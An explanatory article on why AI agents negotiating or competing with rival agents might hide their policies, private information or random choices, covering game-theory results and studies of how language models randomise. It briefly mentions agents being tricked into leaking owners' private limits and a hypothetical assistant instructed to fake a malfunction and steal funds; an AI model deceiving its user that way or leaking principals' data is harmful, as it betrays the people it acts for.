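# Why AI agents may want to stay opaque or unpredictable to rivals

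## What an agent can hide, and what a rival can do with it

An agent is opaque to a rival when the rival cannot learn something about it that bears on how to deal with it: what it will do next, how it decides, what it privately knows or wants, or how it is built. Game theorists have long studied the value of opacity and its opposite, transparency, mostly for people, firms and states. AI agents, which are programs that act and make deals on someone's behalf, change the question because a rival may be able to copy a program and look inside it. Rivals here are other agents with their own goals. Concealment from an AI system's developers or overseers is a separate problem.

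Suppose two AI agents are haggling over a secondhand folding bicycle. The seller has told her agent to ask for $75 and accept nothing under $50. The buyer has told his to start low and stop at $80. Any price from $50 to $80 would suit both people. Before the first offer, the marketplace operator proposes giving each agent a complete copy of the other, including its code and instructions. With a copy of the seller's agent, the buyer's agent could see the $50 minimum, offer exactly that, and wait. It could also find out whether the seller told her agent not to mention a broken latch.

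Something close to this has happened, though without the exchange of copies. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, built on its Claude models, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings without human approval. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Their instructions included the owners' asking prices and spending limits. One seller's agent offered a folding bicycle for about $75 and settled at $65 with a buyer's agent that had already told the whole market it could spend up to $100. Anthropic warns that someone could trick an agent in such a market into revealing information it should keep private.

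### Four things to hide

A complete copy reveals several things at once. It helps to consider them separately because an agent can often hide one while publishing another.

The next action is the move an agent is about to make, such as an offer of $55. A rival who knows it can choose the best reply. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose its actions. A rival who knows the policy can work out how the agent would respond to anything the rival might try, and choose the move that gets the response it likes best. In game theory, an agent's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as its costs, values and strength. A rival who knows the type knows how far it can push before the agent walks away. The implementation is the program, including its code, its weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) and its random seed (the number from which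 a program generates choices that look random). A rival who has the implementation can run the agent in private and practise against it as often as it likes.

How much a rival learns from an agent's implementation depends on which parts of it leak. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third. An opponent who can analyse the robot but not predict its source of randomness learns only those three probabilities, which are no help. An opponent who can also predict the randomness learns the exact move and wins every time. Similarly, in the bicycle example, a rival who has the weights of the seller's agent but not her instructions has a good model of how the agent bargains but doesn't know that it will stop at $50.

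### Some terms from game theory

A game is a formal description of a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player likes each outcome. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which police hold two suspects and need one to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both testify, each gets 1. If only one testifies, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each suspect gets a higher payoff by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify.

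That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both suspects would be better off if both stayed silent, but neither can bring that about alone. Moving to joint silence would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. No such improvement is possible in a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors for a stake, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

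A player who always chooses rock follows a pure strategy, while a mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Turocy and von Stengel show why a player would want a mixed strategy, using the example of a software vendor and a customer tempted to break the licence. If the customer cheats and the vendor doesn't inspect, the customer gains 10 and the vendor loses 10. If the vendor inspects an honest customer, the vendor loses 1. If an inspection catches cheating, the customer loses 90 and the vendor loses 6 because of the hassle. The customer will cheat if the vendor never inspects, but will be honest if the vendor always inspects, which leaves the vendor no reason to keep inspecting. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The vendor inspects one time in ten, which makes the customer's expected gain from cheating zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0), and the customer cheats one time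 in five. The vendor loses 2 on average.

The vendor can do better through commitment, a binding choice of action or policy made before the other side chooses. If it publicly commits to inspecting one time in five, the customer would lose 10 on average by cheating, so the customer complies. The vendor then loses only 0.2 on average, from inspecting. Any rate above one in ten would deter cheating. The vendor therefore gains by publishing its policy, as long as it hides its next action. A customer who knew which inspections were coming would comply for those and cheat the rest of the time, and the vendor's average loss would rise to 8.2.

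A commitment has no effect unless the other side knows about it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) gives the example of two drivers racing towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One driver might throw the steering wheel out of the window to make the other swerve, but has less reason to do so if the other driver cannot see it.

Hiding a type can also be worth money. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's games, a start-up faces a large software company and thinks it equally likely that the company does or doesn't have a strong competing product in development. If the company announces a product, the start-up must either sell out to it or stay in the market. At equilibrium, a weak company, one without such a product, bluffs half the time, and the company earns $9 million on average across its two types. If the start-up could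 see the company's type, it would sell out to a strong company and stay in against a weak one, and under the same payoffs the average would fall to $6 million. The whole $3 million difference comes from the cases in which the company is strong, because the start-up often suspects a bluff, stays in and loses. The weak company averages zero either way, but its bluffs are what make the start-up doubt a strong company's announcement.

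Transparency is mutual when each agent can read the other, and one-sided when only one can, as it would be if the marketplace gave a copy to the bicycle's buyer alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the term in the mutual sense, for programs that can access each other's internal workings, and counts company bylaws and national constitutions among the "programs" that players can read this way.

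### Why knowing more can hurt

An agent acting alone can't expect to do worse by learning more, because it can ignore what it learns. A hiker who hears a weather forecast, for example, can still do what she would have done without it. Blackwell's theorem, a classic result in statistics, implies that adding noise to what a lone decision-maker observes can never raise her expected payoff. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) examine what happens to this theorem when there are other players. It no longer holds, because the others adjust to what a player knows.

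Their example is a market with two producers, and Turocy and von Stengel give numbers for such a market. Two chip makers each decide to produce 0, 3, 4 or 6 million chips. The profit per chip, in dollars, is 12 minus the total number of chips in millions. When neither sees the other's decision, both make 4 million and each earns $16 million. If the first firm instead makes an irrevocable choice that the second sees before deciding, the first makes 6 million chips and earns $18 million. The second firm's best reply is to cut back to 3 million, which earns it $9 million, $7 million less than when it couldn't see the first firm's choice.

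Unlike the hiker, the second firm can't credibly promise to ignore what it sees. If the first firm believed that the second would make 4 million chips regardless, it would make 4 million itself. But once the first firm has committed to making 6 million, the second earns $9 million by cutting back and $8 million by sticking to 4 million chips, and the first firm can work this out. The harm comes from the first firm knowing that the second can see its output. If the second firm had looked in secret, the first would have made its usual 4 million and neither would have lost anything.

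A player in the second firm's position would rather not be able to see the first firm's action, while the first firm profits from having it seen. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that an AI agent might be able to prevent itself from seeing a rival's action by choosing not to record new data.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, not just in chip markets, some small change to the game's parameters will give a player less information and a higher expected payoff, unless the analyst rules out such changes beforehand. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) describes exceptions at two extremes in games where one player sends information to another. Players with identical goals gain nothing by hiding information, and when their goals are exactly opposed, extra information does not hurt the player who receives it. In most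 bargaining, the players' goals are somewhere between these extremes.

### What changes when the agents are software

A rival that obtains an AI agent's code can inspect it, or run it in advance in a simulated environment and watch what it does. People also read each other, from faces, reputations and past behaviour, but nobody can copy a human negotiator and practise on the copy. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that copying is normal for software, and that different people may well send copies of the same agent to deal with each other.

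A rival may sometimes be able to predict an agent without seeing its code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a computer game, 18 of them gave their new branch of the code the same name. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the context they have been given. Where these match, agents tend to act alike, so anyone with access to the same model can roughly predict what another agent built on it will do. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where contexts differ. In a negotiation, though, the context is largely the owner's instructions. In Project Deal, every agent in the market that decided who got which goods ran on the same model, so the instructions were most of what one agent had to hide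 from another.

A rival who obtains an agent's program can run it far more easily than understand it. Hadfield and Koh describe how large language models work, with their hundreds of billions of parameters, as largely mysterious. Running the program is enough to predict what the agent will do, if the rival can also guess the context. It is less useful for establishing that the agent will behave well in situations nobody has thought to try.

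### Trust and exploitation

Being readable can help an agent win trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is offered an AI assistant by a company to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company split. But the company might have instructed it to fake a malfunction and steal all the money. Alice cannot tell, so she declines, and she and the company each miss out on $25,000. Inspecting the assistant's code could make the deal possible, even if it costs her something. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, programs that read each other's code before acting can sustain cooperation when the two suspects could not.

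An agent may want to stay opaque so that rivals can't exploit it. The same paper proves that in a zero-sum game, the ability to predict the other player benefits only the predictor. The rock-paper-scissors robot, for example, gains nothing from an opponent who knows its next move. Kovařík and colleagues, who devised the robot, expect that an owner facing a pure adversary might deliberately obfuscate the agent's design, while one who wants the other side's trust might make the agent easier to analyse or even help pay for the analysis.

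The bicycle sale mixes the two. Between $50 and $80, every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer, so each agent would like to read the other without being read. But an honest seller wants the buyer to be able to check whether the latch works, and the marketplace's offer of a complete copy would let the buyer do that only by showing him the $50 as well.

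## Unpredictable actions in competitive games

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, and reveal their coins at the same moment. If the coins match, one player, the matcher, wins $1 from the other, the mismatcher. If they differ, the mismatcher wins $1 from the matcher. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no deal to make, unlike the buyer and seller of the bicycle, who both gain from one.

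A mismatcher who always plays heads loses $1 a round once the matcher notices. One who plays heads 60% of the time loses 20 cents a round on average, because the matcher can play heads every time and win 60% of rounds. Playing heads half the time prevents such losses only if the order is also unpredictable. A player who alternates heads and tails loses every round to a rival who spots the pattern. If each choice is an independent, fair coin toss that the rival can't foresee, the player breaks even on average whatever the rival does.

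### Guess the number

In a second game, a hider picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and a seeker gets one guess. The hider wins 1 point if the guess misses and loses 1 point if it hits. If the hider picks every number with equal probability, any guess hits one time in ten, so the hider wins an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points a round. If the seeker knows the pick, the hider loses 1 point.

Suppose the hider publishes its policy, or the seeker obtains the hider's program and confirms that it picks each number with probability one tenth. The seeker's best guess is still right one time in ten, and the hider's expected payoff is still 0.8. The hider only needs to keep secret which number it has drawn this time.

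The random choice must also be hidden from the rival. The rock-paper-scissors robot meets this condition if it chooses its move at random during the game. Kovařík and colleagues contrast it with a player called Bob, who chooses at random among three robots that each know only one move. The odds of each move are the same, but Bob has made his random choice before the game, so an opponent who inspects his robot beforehand learns its exact move.

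Choosing a password is like playing the guess-the-number game with far more numbers. In another of the paper's examples, Bob has to keep his profits from working with Alice in a password-protected account. Bob isn't harmed if she knows that he generates passwords at random. But if she could predict the password itself, she could steal the profits, so he would refuse to work with her and both would be worse off.

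### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, v. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the other does, and the other has a mixed strategy that holds the first to v. If u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff when the players use the mixes x and y, then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

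On the left side of the equation, the first player announces a mix and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player announces first. Since the two sides are equal, a player with an optimal mix loses nothing by announcing it. This isn't true of pure strategies. A hider who announces a definite number gets −1, while one who hears the seeker's guess first gets +1. With optimal mixes, the hider gets 0.8 on average in either order.

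The guarantee holds only for an optimal mix. A player whose mix is biased does have something to lose by publishing it.

### What a bias or a leak costs

If the seeker guesses a number that the hider picks with probability q, the hider's expected payoff is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. A seeker who knows the probabilities will guess the most likely number. People tend to have a favourite number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled studies in which psychologists asked 1,770 people for a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% said 7. Those people weren't hiding from anyone, but a hider with the same habit would average only 0.43 a round against a seeker who always guessed 7.

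The same formula applies when the seeker predicts the draw by some other means. If the prediction is right with probability a, the hider's expected payoff is 1 − 2a, so the hider breaks even when the seeker is right half the time. If the hider's mix is uniform but the draw leaks in a fraction r of rounds, and the seeker guesses blindly in the rest, the hider's expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8r. A leak in one round out of ten lowers it from 0.8 to 0.62. The player being predicted has no such margin in matching pennies, because a blind guess is already right half the time. Against any better accuracy, that player loses money on average, 10 cents a round at 55% and 80 cents at 90%.

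### Whose payoffs set the odds

A player will randomize between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always take the better one. In a mixed equilibrium, the probabilities each player uses must therefore make the other player indifferent between the actions it randomizes over, so they depend on the other player's payoffs and not on the player's own.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. In heads-and-tails terms, the mismatcher gets $20 if the coins differ and $10 if they match. The matcher gets $10 if they differ, $20 if both are tails and, in the most lopsided version, $80 if both are heads. The matcher should still play heads half the time, because the $80 payoff doesn't change the mismatcher's payoffs, and only an even split leaves the mismatcher indifferent between heads and tails. The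 mismatcher has to adjust by playing heads one time in eight, so that the matcher expects $18.75 from either choice.

This account is odd because an indifferent player has no reason to get the odds exactly right. John Harsanyi offered an answer in 1973, now known as the purification theorem. Suppose that in ordinary matching pennies each player has a slight private taste for heads or tails, which varies from round to round and is equally likely to go either way. Each player follows its taste without tossing a coin, but to its rival it seems to play heads half the time. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, mixed equilibria are the limit of such situations as the private differences in payoffs shrink to zero.

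On this reading, an agent's moves look random to a rival because they depend on private information, the agent's type, which the agent needs to keep secret. A program with no random element can still be unpredictable if its move depends on something in its instructions that the rival can't see, but a rival who learns it can predict every move.

### When it pays to announce the odds

In a zero-sum game, publishing an optimal mix does no harm. In other games it can help, as it did for the software vendor that announced how often it would inspect. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that in a finite two-player game, a leader who can visibly commit to a mix does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment, if the follower replies in its own interest and breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium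 mix, to which the follower's equilibrium strategy is a best reply, and may find a better one. The condition about ties matters little in most games, because the leader can shift its odds slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants. With three or more players, the leader can lose this advantage.

The gain can be large. In the $80 game, if the matcher commits to playing heads 49% of the time, the mismatcher does slightly better with heads ($15.10 on average) than with tails ($14.90), so it plays heads. The matcher then collects the $80 prize in 49% of rounds and averages $44.30, up from $18.75 in equilibrium. The mismatcher also averages 10 cents more than in equilibrium.

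The matcher still has to hide each draw, because a mismatcher who saw the coin would hold the matcher to $10 every time. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the mismatcher is playing heads, the matcher would prefer to play heads every time, and a mismatcher who suspected that would go back to tails.

### Poker programs

Poker players need to hide their cards as well as their random choices. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Its strategy is so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent who knew all of it would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. The team put the strategy online. Cepheus needed to hide only its cards and its random choices in a given hand.

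No-limit poker is too large a game for this, so programs use rougher approximations. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Each night it computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used and its strategy handled only roughly. In the same year Viliam Lisý and Bowling found that other strong no-limit programs, also designed to approximate equilibrium, lost heavily to a simple method for finding their weak points. A program can evidently beat good players and still be vulnerable to an opponent who has studied its policy.

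### How well language models randomise

Language models are mostly predictable by default, even though they draw each word at random from a set of probabilities. Ansari calculated the exact probabilities that 18 families of small, openly downloadable models gave to each number when asked for a random one. For numbers from 1 to 10, the most likely number was 7 in 28 of 33 set-ups with models trained to follow instructions. For numbers from 1 to 30, the instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.7%. As a hider, it would average about −0.99 a round against a seeker who always guessed 17, compared with 0.93 for a hider that chose uniformly. The base version, which had not had that training, gave its most likely number a probability of only 6%, so it would average 0.88 against a seeker who always guessed that number. Instruction training made the choice less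 uniform in all 15 of the pairs that Ansari could compare.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models against an opponent that exploited such biases. Versions of Llama 3.1 hid in one of seven places from a seeker that could see the model's probabilities, but not its actual choice, and always looked in the most likely place. The score was the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A hider choosing uniformly at random would score 71, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51 and Meta's instruction-trained version scored −38. Most rivals would have far less access to a model than this seeker had.

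Newer models that reason before answering can often work out the right odds, but they don't play by them. Foster tested six models, three open and three commercial, on the lopsided matching pennies game. Each decision was a single play in a fresh conversation, with no real money at stake. When the matcher's prize for heads was at its highest, the models in that role played heads in 95 to 99.7% of replies, although the equilibrium is 50%. Similarly, 96% of people chose heads in the experiment from which Foster took the game. In most of the replies Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium odds correctly, then justified picking one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 observed that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

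Predictable play costs the matcher money. If the matcher plays heads 97% of the time, a mismatcher who always plays tails earns $19.70 a round instead of $15, and the matcher earns $10.30 instead of $18.75.

A rival with its own copy of the model may not need to collect past choices to predict what it will do. Foster gave two copies of each model the same prompt in the matcher's role, and for five of the six models, the copies chose the same action 90 to 100% of the time.

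Showing a model its own past choices evens out the totals but can make it switch too often. Foster asked the models to choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, with a record of their earlier choices. Five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, and every one of Gemma 4's 48 sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that larger Llama and Qwen models also came close to a 50–50 split by alternating when they played 50 rounds of matching pennies. When the random element in the models' word choice was switched off, one player won every round of some matches, even though the overall frequencies exactly matched the equilibrium. The losing model did not adapt, although it could see the earlier rounds.

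An outside source of randomness helps a lot if the model uses it. Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. When the prompt also stated the odds to play, all six models used the tool almost every time, and their errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, roughly what chance alone would produce. Results varied in the game, where the models had to find the odds themselves. Foster estimated what an opponent could earn, without using a live one, by choosing the best reply to half of a model's answers to each prompt and scoring it against the other half.

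| Model | Opponent's gain over equilibrium, no tool | Opponent's gain with tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

When Haiku and Luna had the tool, the gains against them were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haiku used it in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when the matcher had a bigger prize for heads.

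In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) tested whether models choose to randomise, separately from whether they can. Five models played a horse-racing game in which picking at random from one's remaining horses is an equilibrium, and each privately received an optional random pick. The weaker models tended to ignore it whatever the prompt. The stronger ones were more likely to follow it when told that random play was the equilibrium, but they stopped following it against weak opponents whose habits they could exploit. Exploiting an opponent can win more than equilibrium play, but it also makes a player predictable.

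A model can also make its own random draw. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told a model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its move from the string, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by three. They tested this in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. The model's average score was close to zero, which is the equilibrium result. A model simply told to play at random did worse. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. The string must also stay private, because anyone who reads it can repeat the calculation.

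Foster advises an owner who knows the right odds to give the agent both the odds and the random device, rather than let it decide whether to randomise.

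## How using private information gives it away

An agent that randomises has to hide each random choice only until it acts on it. Private information, such as the lowest price a seller will accept, is harder to keep secret because acting on it may reveal it to a rival.

The value of information depends on who else has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) describes two players looking for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each player searches one place. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, they get 1/2 each. If neither knows where the treasure is, each expects 1/2. If only one knows, she always searches the right place, while her rival does so half the time, so she averages 3/4 and her rival 1/4. If both know, they both search the right place and each gets 1/2 again.

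The paper is about an AI adviser that wants to help one player, the defender, against an attacker, but both players hear its advice. Such advice is useless to her in the treasure game, but it helps in another of the paper's games because some facts are useful to only one side. That game has four equally likely states. A defender who knows the state is sure to win in two of them, and an attacker who knows it is sure to win in the other two. A player without that knowledge wins half the time. If the adviser always announces the state, each side wins half the time, just as they would without an adviser. If it announces only the states that favour the defender, she wins three times in four. When the adviser keeps quiet, the attacker can tell that the state favours him, but not which of his two states it is, so he still wins only half the time. The defender would do no better if the adviser told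 her everything in private, so in this game she loses nothing by sharing facts that only she can use.

### A secret that has to last

These contests take place once. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) traces the theory of what happens when players repeat them to reports that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out the standard model, in which chance picks one of two zero-sum games and the players play it round after round. One player knows which game it is, and the other knows only the odds. Both see every move, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which could reveal the game.

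The standard example can be told as a story about a smuggler whose buyer is waiting in one of two harbours, north or south, with equal probability. The smuggler knows which. Each night he lands at one harbour while a patrol guards one. He wins 1 from the patrol if he reaches the buyer while the patrol is at the other harbour, and nothing otherwise. The patrol always finds out where he landed, but not whether he made a sale.

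| Smuggler's payoff | Buyer north, patrol south | Buyer north, patrol north | Buyer south, patrol south | Buyer south, patrol north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lands south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one night, the smuggler should go straight to the buyer. The patrol guards the wrong harbour half the time, so he earns 1/2 on average. But if he does this on the first of many nights, the patrol learns where the buyer is and guards that harbour from then on. He earns nothing after that, so his average total over 100 nights is still 1/2.

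He does much better by ignoring what he knows and tossing a coin each night. He lands at the buyer's harbour half the time, and the patrol is elsewhere on half of those nights, so he earns 1/4 a night on average for as long as the game lasts, or 25 over 100 nights. The patrol learns nothing from his landings, even if it knows he is tossing a coin.

A smuggler who didn't know where the buyer was could earn the same 1/4. In the long run, the smuggler's earnings depend on the patrol not knowing where the buyer is. If the patrol could read an informed smuggler's instructions, as a rival might read an AI agent's, it would guard the buyer's harbour from the start and he would earn nothing.

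The smuggler can profit from his knowledge on the last night, because giving it away then can't hurt him later. If he tosses a coin on the first four nights and goes to the buyer on the fifth, he earns 1.5 in total, an average of 0.3 a night instead of 0.25.

### How much to reveal

Aumann and Maschler found a general rule for how much an informed player can earn. Let p be the probability the uninformed player assigns to one of the two games. If neither player uses information about which game it is, they are in effect playing the average of the two, weighted by p. The value of that average game is u(p).

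In the smuggler's case, let p be the probability that the buyer is in the north. If he lands there with probability x, he earns px on average when the patrol is in the south and (1 − p)(1 − x) when it is in the north. He protects himself best by making these equal, which means setting x = 1 − p. He then earns

u(p) = p(1 − p),

which is 1/4 when the odds are even and 0 when the patrol is certain where the buyer is.

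Aumann and Maschler proved that when both sides play optimally, the informed player's long-run average payoff is cav u(p), the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The graph of cav u is like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u, running in a straight line over any dips.

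The straight stretches represent partial revelation. An informed player can let his first move depend partly on what he knows, which shifts the rival's belief from p to either q or r. These shifts must average out to zero, because a rival who expected to become more confident would already be more confident. If the informed player then ignores his information, he earns u(q) or u(r) in each later round. His average payoff is the height at p of the straight line joining the points at q and r on the graph of u, and cav u(p) is the highest average he can get by choosing q and r.

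The informed player can't beat this rate in the long run because his rival's belief can't keep moving. It has to stay between 0 and 1, and each use of the information tends to push it towards one end. After enough rounds the belief barely moves, so the informed player is acting almost as if he knew nothing. Renault gives a limit on what he can earn in the meantime. Over T nights, the smuggler can earn at most √T more than the long-run rate would give him, or 100 on top of 2,500 over 10,000 nights.

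The smuggler's u is already concave, so cav u is the same as u and he should reveal nothing. Changing every 1 in his table to −1 means he should reveal everything instead. Suppose there is no buyer, but one harbour is a dead end. The smuggler loses 1 if he lands there when the patrol is guarding it, and he can always escape from the other harbour. If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin, he loses an average of 1/4 a night. If he always lands at the safe harbour, the patrol soon works out which one is the dead end but can't use that knowledge, and he never loses. Here u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and negative between them, so cav u is zero throughout and full revelation is best.

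*Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) works through a game by Shmuel Zamir in which the informed player should reveal part of what she knows. In essence, the state is A or B with equal probability, and in each round the informed player announces one or the other, truthfully or not. At the same moment, her rival guesses A, guesses B or challenges her announcement. The rival loses 4 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one. A rival who challenges loses 2 if the announcement is true and wins 2 if it is false.

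If the informed player always tells the truth, the rival soon guesses correctly every time and loses nothing. If her announcements are random, the rival can challenge every one and break even. Suppose instead that she chooses an announcement once, making it true with probability t, and repeats it in every round. The rival then loses an average of 4(1 − t) a round by believing her, and 2t − 2(1 − t), or 4t − 2, by challenging her. When t is 3/4, the rival loses 1 a round either way, so she earns 1 a round instead of 0. She must not choose again each round, because the true announcement would then come up three times in four, and the rival could find the state by counting.

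The rival can't hold her below 1 even if it knows her policy, including the three-in-four odds. This matches the minimax result that a player can publish an optimal mix without loss. That result can fail in an endless game where both players have secrets. Renault describes an example by Mertens and Zamir in which one player can guarantee itself no more than −1/4 a round, but the other can't guarantee to hold that player below 0. Each side would gain from learning the other's policy before choosing its own, so each has a reason to hide its policy.

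A secret lasts longer if the facts keep changing. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies a game in which the state, which only one player knows, can switch between rounds. Whenever the informed player reveals nothing, the rival's belief moves back towards the long-run odds. The informed player may then reveal information when the rival holds certain beliefs and reveal nothing otherwise.

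People find it hard to ignore what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler had subjects play three kinds of game, lasting one to five rounds, in which the informed player's best policy was to reveal all, part or none of their private information, depending on the game. Informed players used their information very accurately when it paid to do so, but they couldn't completely ignore it when they should have. On average, they still did no worse than they would have without it, and the information was worth less in longer games, as the theory predicts.

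### When the rival knows who is informed

In a zero-sum game, having more information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends this result to a broad class of games with infinitely many possible actions. The smuggler, for example, can always fall back on his coin, which earns him 1/4 a night whatever the patrol believes about what he knows. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) adds the condition that the players must agree on the odds to begin with, and shows that even a minor departure from shared beliefs or from strictly opposed interests can lead a player to refuse information.

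Mattsson and colleagues give a small example in which information hurts the player who receives it. The state is A or B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses left or right. Each pair of payoffs lists the defender's first.

| Defender's action | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
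| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the state declines to guess, because a wrong guess would lower her payoff so much. The attacker's best reply is to choose right, and she gets 3. Suppose instead that an adviser privately tells her the state, and the attacker knows she has been told. He expects her to guess correctly, so he chooses left and she gets 2, which is 1 less than she gets without the information. If she had learned the state without his knowing, he would have chosen right and she would have got 4, which is 1 more than without the information.

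Neyman (1991) argues in *The positive value of information* that a game in which a player is informed and one in which she isn't are different games, because the other players' knowledge about her differs too. Neyman embeds both situations in one larger game and shows that a player can't end up worse off in that game if her own information improves and nobody else's changes.

The defender can't credibly promise to ignore what she knows. Once she knows the state, a correct guess gains her 1 more than declining, whichever way the attacker moves. The chip maker that saw its rival's output couldn't make such a promise either, though the smuggler could.

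### News that destroys insurance

Early news can hurt everyone who hears it. Suppose one farmer harvests 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, while a neighbour with different land harvests 80 in a wet year and 200 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to share their harvests equally, each gets 140 sacks whatever the weather. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who expects 200 sacks won't want to share. Each farmer still averages 140 sacks over wet and dry years, but is no longer protected from the years that yield only 80.

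*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes the general effect. It shows that a community of risk-averse people, who prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep the future secret until they had traded. Once the farmers have a binding agreement, the forecast does them no harm.

The same news can be very profitable for someone who hears it alone. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in the other, and people can trade claims to corn in either state. Someone who secretly learns that the good state is coming can trade his claims on the bad state, which are about to become worthless, for more claims on the good one and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and everyone ends up with 200, as they would have without the news.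 As in the treasure game, the private gain comes from other people's losses.

News is more useful when people can do something with it besides trade, such as planting a different crop. Hirshleifer notes that this benefit must be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects and finds conditions under which public information does more harm than good, even if it is free and precise.

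### Why an agent may be unable to promise silence

The defender in the guessing game would do better if her adviser could promise to tell her nothing. But the adviser wants to help her, and once it knows the state, telling her raises her payoff whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out.

Mattsson and colleagues show that an adviser that speaks only in public can do much more damage. In their example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The adviser knows and can publish proof. The defender's payoff is again listed first.

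| Defender's type | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so he launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2, whichever type she is. With an adviser, a strong defender gets 3 instead, because the adviser publishes proof of her strength and the attacker holds off. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average across the two types falls from 2 to −3.5.

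The adviser is honest, well informed and entirely on the defender's side, but it harms her because it can decide whether to speak after seeing her type. If it could bind itself beforehand to stay silent whatever her type, and the attacker knew this, her payoff would return to 2. A promise alone wouldn't work, because the adviser would want to break it whenever she turned out to be strong.

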